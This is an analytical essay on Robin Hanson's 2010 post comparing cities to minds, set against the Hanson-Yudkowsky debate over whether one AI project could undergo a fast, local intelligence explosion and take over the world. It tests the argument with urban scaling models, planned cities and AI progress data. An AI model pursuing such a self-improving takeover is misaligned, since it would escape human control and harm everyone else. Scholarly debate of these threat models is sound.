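# Hanson's "Is the City-ularity Near?": cities as an argument against a sudden, local AI takeoff

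## What Hanson's 2010 post argues

*Is The City-ularity Near?* is a short satirical post that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published on his blog Overcoming Bias on 9 February 2010. He imagines that some very clever people discover a deep theory of cities, build a city far better than any other, and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody believes this could happen, and Hanson thinks much the same reasons for doubt apply to a story about artificial intelligence that many of his readers took seriously.

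### The dispute behind it

The story came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson argued there over whether an AI could "go foom", meaning improve itself so that its ability rises very fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. In his post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and he expected the resulting machine to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Ten days later, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

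Hanson summarised the case for foom early in the debate. A machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, which people cannot do to their brains. The smarter it gets, the better it gets at this, so its growth rate rises. And a system that grows faster eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, the money collected grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate depends on the sum already gathered, dy/dt = my, and the sum grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that the loop has never been complete in history so far, because evolution shaped brains and brains produced science, but nobody used science to rewire the brain. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own thinking would close the loop. He did not believe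 that equations like these could describe a real AI, and he allowed that the loop might die out at once, as when a program that speeds up other programs runs on its own code, gains a single boost and stops. But he thought a moderate pace, between that and a foom, was very unlikely. Hanson answered that dozens of factors usually speed each other up at the same time, that the result is nearly always steady exponential growth, and that a foom would need one loop much stronger than everything working against it.

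Hanson's main objection was to the claim that the takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected the scenario objected to "fast" instead. Popular retellings tend to leave this out. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander tells newcomers that Hanson expected a gradual change over decades and Yudkowsky expected a lightning-fast one. That summary is fair but incomplete, because Hanson was willing to consider a world economy that doubled every month. He did not believe that one small team would produce that growth while everyone else stood still.

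Hanson rejected the idea of a local explosion, a foom inside one project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and ends stronger than the rest of the world together. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his fullest description of it, in which all this happens within "days to months". In December 2008 Hanson guessed that it would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky thought that was too much for a week. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, and then to grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology.

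Hanson had already answered this scenario with an analogy in November 2008. He imagined UberTool, a company that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeping the best for itself until it can "take over the world", and he asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that Engelbart failed because tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought he failed because his results did not feed back into his team's abilities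 quickly or deeply enough.

### The post, step by step

Hanson opens with money. The land around New York City, leaving out the buildings, was worth trillions of dollars, and he says that most of this value comes from how the place is organised. People want to be there because they expect to deal profitably with the other people who will be there. Anyone who could create the same expectation on another fifty-mile square could sell the land for a vast profit, and Earth, he notes, has 72,000 such squares. (That count includes the oceans; dry land has room for about 21,000.)

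Yet New York took most of its shape long ago, around horses, cars and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Different people know different parts, mostly from rough experience. So it seems that whoever works out the theory would gain enormously.

Hanson then turns to satire. He imagines "super-duper smarties" who think hard until they produce a mathematical theory of cities. They design a city around the newest technology, including flying Segways and gene-modified pigeons. Every improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the gain from every further improvement, "in a grand spiral of bigger gains". People flock in from around the world and pay trillions. The founders spend the money on better theories, which lead to better cities and more trillions, and finally on a war machine designed with the same insights, which they use to enslave everybody else.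 The most important cause in the world would then be making sure that the "friendly freedom fighters" find the theory first. This is clearly aimed at Yudkowsky, who was urging people to make sure that the first AI to go foom was what he called a Friendly one.

Hanson then stops arguing in that voice and rejects the idea. He says people do not believe in a city-ularity because they do not believe a flash of insight could ever yield such a theory. "What makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right." New technology does allow better cities, but it improves gradually, so no city suddenly becomes vastly better than the others. Each change also has costs to weigh against the hoped-for gain. He grants that change may be cheaper in a city built from scratch, but only builders who are very sure which changes are good can benefit from that.

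The last paragraph applies this argument to AI. Hanson is sceptical of a "blank-slate" explosion in mind design, meaning one that begins when somebody designs a mind from theory instead of building it step by step from what already works. He concedes that a theory allowing vast, sudden gains in mental efficiency would change matters, "but there isn't" one. He argues that minds, like cities, are large structures with interdependent parts, and that nobody ever knows enough to redesign one on a vast scale.

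Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 book reprints the post as chapter 32, among chapters from December 2008 and directly before Yudkowsky's long post on recursive self-improvement. This placement may mislead readers about the post's role in the debate, because Yudkowsky's post is fourteen months older and cannot be a reply. The book includes many of the comments the two men left under each other's posts, but none from this one. It also replaces "singularity", a term for a runaway rise in machine intelligence, with "intelligence explosion", which obscures the pun in Hanson's title.

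### The land figures

Hanson put the New York area's land at $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. He multiplied the whole area, about 2,750 square miles, by the average price per square foot, which was $71.95 in 2002 and $366.08 in the first half of 2006. The prices came from *The Price of Land in the New York Metropolitan Area*, a 2008 study by Haughwout, Orr and Bedoll for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. This method is risky because the averages come from parcels that happened to sell, and sales clustered in the most densely built districts, where land is most expensive. Haughwout and colleagues estimated that a plot five miles from the Empire State Building cost about twice as much as a similar plot ten miles away. They also warned that their averages overstate the rise in prices. The raw average rose nearly eightfold between 1999 and 2006, but after adjusting for the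 type and location of the plots, they found that residential land prices rose a little more than fivefold and commercial land prices roughly doubled.

From the 2002 figure Hanson concluded that the New York area held over 30% of all the real estate in developed countries, which *The Economist* had valued at $62 trillion. He assumed that land makes up a third of the value of real estate. On that assumption $5.5 trillion of land implies $16.5 trillion of property, or about 27% of the total. To pass 30% one has to scale up for the fifth of the area that, by Hanson's guess, the study left out, and then the answer is about 33%. (The 2013 book drops the guess about coverage and keeps the "over 30%".)

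The one-third share is the weaker assumption. Albouy and Ehrlich (2014) find in *Metropolitan Land Values and Housing Productivity* that land accounts for about a third of housing costs on average across American cities, but that the share rises where land is expensive. One commenter under the post put land's share above four-fifths for New York City. At four-fifths, the same land value implies less than $7 trillion of property, and New York's share falls to about 11% before any scaling up.

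Later work makes the 2006 figure look far too high. In *Metropolitan Land Values* (2018), Albouy, Ehrlich and Shin estimated how land prices fall with distance from each city's centre and added up the values district by district. They put New York's land at about $2.5 trillion on average from 2005 to 2010. That number is not directly comparable with Hanson's because it covers a much smaller area, 749 square miles of urban land without the New Jersey suburbs. But they also valued all urban land in US metropolitan areas at $30.4 trillion in 2006. Hanson's $28 trillion for New York would leave only $2.4 trillion for Los Angeles, Chicago and every other city in the country.

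None of this weakens the argument. Hanson himself writes "Whatever the exact number", and he only needs a much better city to be worth a fortune to whoever could design one, which would be true even at a tenth of his estimate.

### The premises, and what would defeat them

Without the jokes, the reasoning is short:

1. Cities work well mainly because of many details, so no theory of cities could give one group a sudden, large lead.
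2. Minds are like cities in this respect.
3. So no theory of mind design will give one AI project a sudden, large lead.

The argument is a reductio by parallel case. Hanson applies his opponent's reasoning about AI to cities, where it leads to an absurd conclusion, so the opponent must find a relevant difference between AI and cities or give up the reasoning. A parody alone cannot show which step went wrong, so he also offers a diagnosis, the details claim: a system's performance comes mostly from many specific, mutually adapted parts, and little from a general theory or overall design. He denies the flash of insight that starts the spiral, but he does not attack the spiral itself. He could hardly do so, since the spiral depends on parts that make each other more valuable, and he relies on the same interdependence when he says that nobody can safely redesign the whole.

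Hanson had linked many details to small leads in November 2008, when he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design": the more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more it varies between competitors. If a city's quality is the sum of n separate choices of similar size, and each planner gets each one more or less right by chance, the typical gap between two planners grows with the square root of n, while the total grows with n. Relative to the total, the gap is therefore fifty times smaller with ten thousand choices than with four. Yudkowsky said he agreed with every factor on Hanson's list, though he wanted to add some, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. The two therefore agreed that lumpiness makes for big leads but disagreed about whether minds are lumpy.

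The sum is also weak because it treats the choices as matters of luck, and luck averages out. A planner with better judgement gains a little on every choice, and those gains add up however many choices there are.

Premise 1 would fail if a theory had made some city suddenly far better than its rivals. It would also lose its force if sudden leads were missing for some other reason, such as the cost of moving millions of people, because cities would then be poor evidence about how much details matter. Premise 2 would fail if minds owed much of their power to a few general principles, as Yudkowsky believed. He wrote in December 2008 that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", the overall design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. The post offers little against this view beyond the comparison itself. "But there isn't" is an assertion, and it gives readers who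 already think such a theory is waiting to be found no new reason to change their minds.

Someone could accept both premises and still expect a local explosion, because the conclusion covers only a lead that comes from a theory of minds. An AI that worked through thousands of small improvements much faster than everyone else would be the planner with better judgement, and would not need a grand theory to pull ahead. This seems the most serious gap in the post as written. However, Hanson claims only to be sceptical, and showing that a local explosion is possible does not refute that.

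### A different argument from cities

The post is easily confused with a historical argument that also uses cities. In that argument, cities bring together inventive people, whose inventions make the city richer and better, which attracts more inventive people. Cities have been improving themselves this way for thousands of years, yet none has outgrown all the others combined and conquered them, so there is little reason to expect an AI to do so.

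Hanson does not make this historical argument in the post. His nearest remark is that no city is suddenly vastly better than others, which he presents as a consequence of gradual technical progress, without citing any history. In his mock scenario, theorists make the improvements and the city pays for their work. The historical argument resembles a foom more closely in one way, because in it the thing that improves also does the inventing.

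The two arguments need different evidence, and either can fail without the other. A powerful theory of cities would cast doubt on the claim that cities are mostly a matter of details, but it wouldn't change the historical record. Cities may have failed to run away only because crowding cancels the gains from growth, or because neighbours copy whatever works. The record would then be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether a city, or a mind, is mostly a matter of details.

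## Why no city has run away from the others

Cities do have a spiral of the kind Hanson made fun of. People and firms produce more when they are close to many others, because they can share suppliers, find jobs and partners that suit them, and learn from their neighbours. Economists call this extra productivity agglomeration gains. Higher productivity raises pay, which attracts more people, which makes the city more productive still. If nothing held it back, this process would put everyone in one place.

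As a city grows, central land becomes expensive, commutes lengthen and roads clog. Other cities can soon use its good ideas too. Once it is crowded enough, starting another city becomes worthwhile. Any of these limits might stop a runaway city even if somebody had a deep theory of cities.

### What crowding costs, and where the extra people go

In *Urban Structure and Growth* (2007), Rossi-Hansberg and Wright start with an apparent conflict between how cities and whole economies grow. Cities exist because people and capital are more productive when concentrated, so doubling a city's people and capital should more than double its output. But whole economies tend to grow at fairly steady rates, which suggests that doubling everything in a country only doubles its output.

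In their model all of a city's jobs are at its centre, and every resident occupies one plot of land and commutes. A city of N people is a disc whose radius grows with the square root of N, so the average commute grows that way too. Output per worker rises with the size of the city as N^δ, where δ is the strength of the agglomeration gains. (They split δ into two parts, one for the number of workers and one for their skills.) Rent only moves money from one person to another, so what remains per resident after commuting is

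aN^δ − bN^(1/2),

where a stands for productivity and b for the cost of travel. If δ is below 1/2, the second term eventually catches up, and net output per head peaks where N^(1/2 − δ) = 2δa/b. At that size, commuting eats up a share 2δ of everything the city produces. If δ is 1/2 or more, there is no peak, and a planner would want cities as large as possible.

In this model, whether cities run away depends on one number, δ, and real cities seem to be far from the threshold. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues found in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007) that total wages across US metropolitan areas rise with about the 1.12 power of population. That would make δ about 0.12, and probably less, because able people tend to move to big cities and raise the average wage there. The threshold is less certain, because it assumes a round city with one centre, and a city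 with many centres would have milder commuting costs.

If the country's population and capital double, the extra people do better in new cities, because the existing ones are already at their best size. Twice as many cities of the same size produce twice as much, so increasing returns inside each city become constant returns for the country. Rossi-Hansberg and Wright describe a case in which growth rates "would diverge to infinity" without cities, but the founding of new cities brings growth down to the rate of population growth. They also cite a count in which the number of cities in the world more than doubled over four decades, with new cities accounting for 26% of the increase in urban population.

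Somebody has to organise the move, because nobody gains by going alone to an empty site. In the model, competing land developers do this by paying firms and workers to come. Hanson's imagined city-builder has a similar task, since he has to make people expect that others will be there.

The model is weaker evidence about a city that improves by itself. In the model, a new technique reaches every city in an industry at once, which rules out a lasting local lead by assumption. The best size for a city also rises with the square of output per worker, so under the model's formula a city that doubled its output per worker would grow four times as large before crowding stopped it. A city that continued to find such improvements, and kept them to itself, could keep growing.

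### A candidate for the missing theory

When Hanson wrote that nobody understood cities at a deep level, a team led by physicists had already published what looked like a start on understanding them. Bettencourt and colleagues collected figures for metropolitan areas in the United States, China and Europe, and fitted each quantity Y to a power of population, Y = Y0·N^β. The exponents fell into three groups, which correspond to three kinds of growth in an equation they then derived.

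| Exponent | Examples | Growth if resources scale this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β below 1 | petrol stations 0.77, road surface 0.83, electrical cables 0.87 | slows down and stops at a ceiling |
| β about 1 | housing 1.00, jobs 1.01 | exponential |
| β above 1 | wages 1.12, serious crime 1.16, patents 1.27 | ever faster, infinite at a finite date |

On these figures, a city with twice the population pays about 9% more in wages per head, files about 21% more patents per head, and has about 15% fewer petrol stations per head.

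Eight months after Hanson's post, Bettencourt and West (2010) called for a science of how city growth affects society, in a *Nature* article titled *A unified theory of urban living*. They wrote that size determines most characteristics of a city, while "history, geography and design have secondary roles", a passage that Shalizi (2011) quotes against them in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*. Their view is close to the opposite of Hanson's, which is that cities work by getting many details right. But their theory would be of little use to a city trying to take over the world, because if design is secondary, a brilliant designer has little to gain, and the only strategy the theory suggests is to grow.

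The growth equation is closer to what Hanson had in mind. It starts from a budget. A city has resources Y, keeping one resident for a unit of time costs R, and adding one resident costs E. Whatever upkeep leaves over goes into growth, so Y = RN + E·dN/dt, and with the power law for Y this becomes

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

When β is below 1, upkeep catches up with resources and the population levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals stop growing for the same reason. When β is 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, resources per head rise with every newcomer. A city that starts with a population below (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)) cannot cover its upkeep and shrinks, but a larger one grows faster and faster, and in the equation its population becomes infinite at a finite date.

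If one leaves out upkeep, dN/dt = kN^β. The solution is N(t) = N(0)·(1 − t/T)^(−1/(β−1)), where g is the initial growth rate and T = 1/((β−1)g) is the time at which N becomes infinite. With β = 1.15 and initial growth of 2% a year, T is 1/(0.15 × 0.02), or about 333 years. Halfway to T, the city would be about a hundred times its original size and growing at 4% a year. If it began with a million people, it would reach Earth's current population after about 247 years.

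Including upkeep makes the date earlier, because a city that still grows by 2% after covering upkeep must have more resources. If adding a resident takes as many resources as maintaining one for twenty years, which is roughly what Bettencourt and colleagues assume, the 333 years shrink to about 167. They estimate only a few decades for a large city, but they simplify by setting R/Y0 to 1. For a city of a million with β = 1.1, this implies initial growth of about 15% a year, which very few cities of that size have ever reached.

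Bettencourt and colleagues argue that this has never happened because resources run short first. The city then stagnates and collapses, unless a major innovation changes the constants in the growth equation and starts a new cycle. Each cycle has to be shorter than the last, because a larger city reaches its next crisis sooner. They point to New York, where successive bursts of faster-than-exponential growth have become shorter, with brief slowdowns between them. But this explanation fits too many growth histories, since any speed-up can count as a cycle and any slowdown as the gap between two cycles. The equation also leaves out rival cities that could draw people away.

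The blow-up also assumes that upkeep per head stays the same as the city grows. If total upkeep instead grows as N^γ, with γ larger than β, the population settles at a finite size even though wages per head keep rising with size. In *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, Sarkar (2026) finds that such a city has one size that is best for the average resident, a larger one that maximises the city's total net benefit, and a still larger one at which costs cancel the benefits. With β = 1.15 and the commuting exponent of 1.5 from the round city above, the second and third sizes are about 15 and 31 times the first. A city can therefore grow far beyond the size that is best for its average resident while its total benefits still exceed its costs.

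It is less clear whether real costs outpace real benefits. In Australian cities, Sarkar finds that average rents and commuting distances rise with population faster than average pay does, but the difference between total rents and total incomes is statistically inconclusive.

Shalizi disputed the power law itself, using output figures for 366 US metropolitan areas. Population accounts for 96% of the variation in total output, but it would account for 94% even if output per head were unrelated to size, because a city with more people produces more in total. Size explains only about a quarter of the variation in output per head. Other curves fit just as well, including one on which output per head levels off in large cities. With that curve, the growth equation gives ordinary exponential growth in the long run and no blow-up.

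Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, present the hypothesis as describing how cities change with size "on average". *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) quotes a reply to Shalizi from the same year, that the other functions fit most urban data well "(but not better)". That may be a fair defence of scaling as a description, but it does not support the predicted blow-up, which lies far beyond the range of city sizes that anyone has measured.

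In the 133 cities with complete data, Shalizi also found that the effect of size disappeared once he controlled for four specialist industries, including finance and management. Firms in these industries need customers from a wide area, so they gather in big cities. If this is why big cities are productive, the leading city depends on the smaller places around it and can't leave them behind. But size may attract those firms in the first place, so the result doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

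The growth equation also assumes that each city follows the curve as it grows, and the evidence for this is worse. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) examines traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all the cities and years gives an exponent of 1.36. But only 31 of the cities individually followed a single power law, and 29 of those had exponents of 1.5 or more. In Albuquerque, the delay per driver eventually fell as the city grew.

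Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, objected that transport policy distorts traffic data, and used Swedish wages instead. He found an exponent of 0.039 for average pay when he compared cities in 2012, and 0.094 when he followed the same cities from 1990 to 2012 and adjusted for education, experience and national growth. So growing cities gained more than the comparison between cities suggests, though the pattern was robust only in the larger ones. Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, defend comparing cities at a single point in time. They argue that exponents measured over time mix the effect of size with general growth, and can become arbitrarily large when a city's population hardly changes.

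The newest test is Marquis and Barthelemy's *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (2026). They followed 19 cities and found that each one's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, whereas comparing the same cities at one date gives exponents of 0.5 to 0.7. For US wages from 1969 to 2015, they found an average exponent of 4 to 5 within cities, against 1.13 between cities in 2006. The wage result may partly reflect general growth, since American wages rose in those decades for many reasons besides city size. The area result is harder to dismiss. Nobody has yet shown that a growing city moves along the curve that the blow-up requires, and size leaves three-quarters of the variation in output per head unexplained, so Hanson's details could account for much of it.

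### Cities built from a plan

If anyone had a powerful theory of city design, it would show up in planned cities. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed to New Songdo, a business city that South Korea was building on land reclaimed from the sea near Incheon. The commenter took it as proof that builders can fund a new city and keep much of the profit, and concluded that "we just don't know how to make dramatically better cities".

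Songdo has borne this out so far. Its planners borrowed a central park from New York and canals from Venice, and added sensors and underground pipes for rubbish. Two decades after construction began, about 200,000 people live there. It is a fairly successful district of greater Seoul, but it does not rival Seoul itself. Still, it is a weak test of Hanson's diagnosis, because people already have jobs, homes and families elsewhere, so a new city fills slowly however good its design is.

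Saudi Arabia's The Line comes closer to the satire, since it began with one bold idea. The government announced it in 2021 as a city without cars, 170 kilometres long, and later said it would be 200 metres wide and 500 metres high, with a planned population of nine million. This shape sacrifices much of what makes cities productive, because it puts people far apart. Two residents picked at random would live about 57 kilometres apart on average, compared with about 3 kilometres in a round city of the same area. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the planners expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres by 2030. Work had largely stopped by late 2025, and in January 2026 the Financial Times reported that The Line faced a redesign on a much smaller scale. The failure fits Hanson's warning about starting from scratch, but because the builders never had a good theory, it is little evidence of what such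 a theory could do.

Shenzhen is probably the best counterexample. In 1980 China made it a special economic zone, with freer rules for trade and foreign investment, and in forty years it grew from a county of some 300,000 people to a city of more than 17 million. Being next to Hong Kong helped, but much of the growth came from a single change of rules, which looks more like an insight than a long list of details. Shenzhen had no lasting monopoly on the idea, though, because China opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984.

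### Cities that did conquer

Rome probably had about a million inhabitants at its height, when the world had perhaps 200 to 300 million, so the largest city held between 0.3% and 0.5% of humanity. London had about 6.5 million people in 1900, or 0.4%. In the United Nations' urbanisation figures for 2025, Jakarta is the largest city, with almost 42 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.5%. City populations depend on where the boundary is drawn. The previous UN edition listed Jakarta at only about 11 million and ranked Tokyo first with 37 million, but the largest city's share is nearly the same either way.

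Meanwhile, the share of people living in cities has risen from a small minority to 45%, so the growth went mostly into additional cities. Rossi-Hansberg and Wright's model predicts this whether or not a city's success depends on getting many details right.

However, a city's power can far exceed its share of population. The city of Rome had less than 1% of the world's people but ruled perhaps a quarter of them. Athens, Carthage, Venice and Tenochtitlan also built empires. None of these cities conquered the world, but that is partly because the world is large.

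These conquests resemble Hanson's mock scenario in one way, because each victory supplied resources for the next. Rome drew soldiers from its defeated neighbours in Italy, and later grain and taxes from its provinces. But it took about three centuries to expand from central Italy to control the whole Mediterranean, and it owed its advantages more to its alliances and army than to how well the city worked. After Rome lost the provinces, its population fell to tens of thousands.

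Leading cities can lose their position in peacetime too. *The growth equation of cities* (Verbavatz and Barthelemy, 2020) analyzes migration data from the United States, Britain, France and Canada and finds that rare, very large movements of people between cities dominate city growth. In the paper's model, these shocks are enough to move cities quickly up and down the rankings, as has happened in France since 1876.

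One commenter on *Is the City-ularity Near?* called the British Empire a limited foom that came from architectural insights, and described the city as the main technology for automation before computers. The reply, which reads like Hanson's own, was that this amounts to a few unusually lumpy innovations among many small gains.

Britain had about 2.5% of the world's people in 1900 and ruled roughly a quarter of them. Its lead in cotton, iron and steam came from a few large inventions and decades of small improvements to them. No single city held that lead, since Manchester, Birmingham, Glasgow and London all had a part in it. Britain couldn't keep the lead either, although Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 with the workings of a cotton mill memorized, and by 1900 the United States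 and Germany both made more steel than Britain did.

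## Whether minds rest on a deep theory or on many details

Minds might not work by getting many details right, even if cities do. Hanson's 2010 post has only a few sentences on why minds would be like cities in this respect. He argued the point at greater length elsewhere, beginning in 2008 with a defence of an unfashionable AI project.

### Cyc and the knowledge bottleneck

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter knowledge by hand, one logical statement at a time. His earlier program EURISKO had improved some of its own rules of thumb and won war-game tournaments with unconventional tactics, but then it stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, while Lenat thought it knew too little and concluded that architecture was overrated. In Lenat's view, a machine needed an enormous amount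 of knowledge before it could ask good questions, read and learn for itself.

In *I Heart CYC* (1 December 2008), Hanson called this view plausible and argued that if architecture matters less than knowledge, a better architecture is less likely to set off an intelligence explosion (foom).

Yudkowsky replied that nearly everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought it would have no knowledge of the world, because a label like "cat" only meant something to the person who typed it. Hanson answered that replacing the words in a human conversation with random symbols would ruin it too. A commenter made a more useful point from codebreaking, where a long enough coded message has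 only one sensible reading. A large enough web of statements might also fit only one set of things in the world, whatever names it used.

Language models have since settled part of this argument. They receive text as arbitrary numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, and learn to use the numbers from the patterns they occur in. If an engineer shuffled which number stood for which piece of text before training, the model would learn just as well. So meaningless symbols can carry usable knowledge, provided there are enough of them and the system learns the connections itself.

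Hanson's forecast for Cyc was wrong. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents, and machines to be able to use it long before they could use ordinary human writing. Developers skipped Cyc and used ordinary writing, and Cyc never came near human-level AI. Lenat's view that machines knew too little has held up much better than Cyc, his solution to that problem.

### The argument from other fields

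In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson gives what he calls his main reason for doubting foom. He starts with five fields in which good theories imply that no simple theory will ever predict everything. Thermodynamics implies that it is very hard to learn the exact state of a physical system. Anyone who could easily predict asset prices would get rich, so few people can. No general method seems able to break every code. Nobody can easily foresee the details of future inventions. And ecologists can't derive the species in a forest from the theory of evolution, because each species has adapted to the others.

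Hanson then adds intelligence to the list. He argues that brains and software are smart because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and that the architecture organising them usually makes only a small difference. If so, there may be no powerful general theory for one project to find first.

The five examples support this step less than they seem to. They are about prediction, and a builder rarely has to predict every detail of what he builds. Engineers make good heat engines without knowing where any molecule is. Prices are hard to predict because traders remove easy profits, and codes are hard to break because codemakers work to keep them secure, but nobody is working to hide the principles of intelligence. A commenter under the post drew a similar distinction between fixed limits and systems that adapt to each new theory. Even in codebreaking, one idea can matter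 a lot. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would break most of the public-key codes then in use, given a large enough quantum computer. Also, nobody can rule out a very big invention if inventions are impossible to foresee.

Ecosystems come closest to Hanson's picture of a mind, since their parts depend on each other. But natural selection, which can be described in a sentence, produced every species in them. Someone with a similar process for building minds would not need to know the details in advance.

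His claim about intelligence therefore needs evidence from brains and AI. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* offers fifteen brief points against a local explosion, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. One groups brains with ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies as complex systems in which architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". This repeats the analogy without adding evidence for it. Another concerns IQ. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Supporters of foom take this as a sign of one general ability, while Hanson thinks it happens because each task draws on many modules. Either explanation would produce the correlation, so the correlation isn't evidence for one over the other.

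Hanson also wrote that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that new architectures were becoming rare. A year later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture that nearly all of today's language models use.

Hanson cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace for his claim that hardware drives progress in algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises the survey. In fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, Grace found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that add up to a fairly smooth curve. This supports Hanson's view that progress comes in small steps, but it does not show that better hardware caused the better algorithms. One reader of Muehlhauser's page complained that Hanson's sources were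 much weaker than his wording, and Muehlhauser agreed.

### Insight and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky said Hanson leaves out insight, meaning knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He imagined creatures that evolve one adaptation for adding five and another for adding six to odd numbers. They could keep collecting such special cases forever, but anyone who understood addition would need none of them.

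Insight matters more in his picture because of recursion, in which an AI rewrites its own thinking. Suppose an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing memories, and it stores its own memories with the old one. Solving this ordinary problem then makes the AI better at solving problems.

Yudkowsky accepted that such a loop can die out, and in the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion* he wrote that most AIs would not take off this way. Hanson replied that this left open which AIs would. The loop keeps going only if each improvement makes further large improvements easy to find, which depends on whether minds have such improvements to find. A commenter under *Recursion Magic* asked what evidence there is that insight helps anyone create an intelligence.

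Yudkowsky's best evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. In a dialogue of 23 November 2008, he imagined two observers, neither of whom had ever seen intelligence, arguing about the first humans. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas, since they share about 95% of human DNA, but only humans have gone to the moon. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and only a few million years separate the two lines. Yudkowsky inferred that evolution, with steady pressure and no insight, improved brains up to the human level without diminishing returns, and that a designer who understood brains should do much better.

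This shows that a small difference in design can make a vast difference in ability, but not that one deep principle explains the difference in design. Yudkowsky himself attributed the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements", each of which made the next possible, which is fairly close to Hanson's view.

Hanson thinks humans beat other primates mainly through culture, and that better brains at first let people innovate faster without making each person much more capable. Culture plausibly has a threshold in how well know-how is copied. Suppose each generation adds one unit of know-how and passes on a share r of everything it has. The stock settles at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.99. A modest improvement in copying could therefore greatly increase what a species can do.

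But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to hold a conversation, so something in the brain has to come first. A small change in the brain's design may have made culture possible, in which case both men would be partly right. This makes the chimpanzee a poor guide to AI, because language models already learn from most of what people have written down and can't get the same jump again by gaining access to culture.

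### A simple algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a newer case for a deep theory in 2025. He believes that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere, starting from random connections. It has about a hundred million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit into the genome, which is small.

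Byrnes therefore expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He guesses that once somebody finds it, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. A small team could then go from unimpressive results to superintelligence with little warning. If he is right, minds are not like cities in the way Hanson's argument requires.

The genome argument is weaker than it sounds. Three billion letters at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, far more than the code that trains a language model. Even if only a small part of that concerns the brain, it leaves room for a great many special-purpose mechanisms. One commenter objected that Byrnes was arguing for something simpler than language models by pointing at a brain that is messier than they are. Another noted that several rival architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it,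 which suggests that scale matters more than design. (They might also share a ceiling because they all belong to one approach, as a reply pointed out.)

Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, and he takes this as a sign that an important discovery has yet to be made. But we would also expect decades of failure to find a compact theory if none exists.

### How many steps made AI better

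A developer makes a language model by starting with a network of random numbers and applying one general procedure, which adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly. The program for this procedure can be short. After training, the network's billions of numbers hold facts, grammar, programming habits and much else that nobody typed in.

Yudkowsky's side can argue that general learning procedures have beaten forty years of hand-coded knowledge. Hanson's side can reply that the network such a procedure produces is useless without its mass of detail. The procedure also didn't come from a deep theory of intelligence, since researchers mostly tried changes and kept the ones that worked.

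The history of those changes is a more direct test of lumpy innovation. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most removals increased the computation by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

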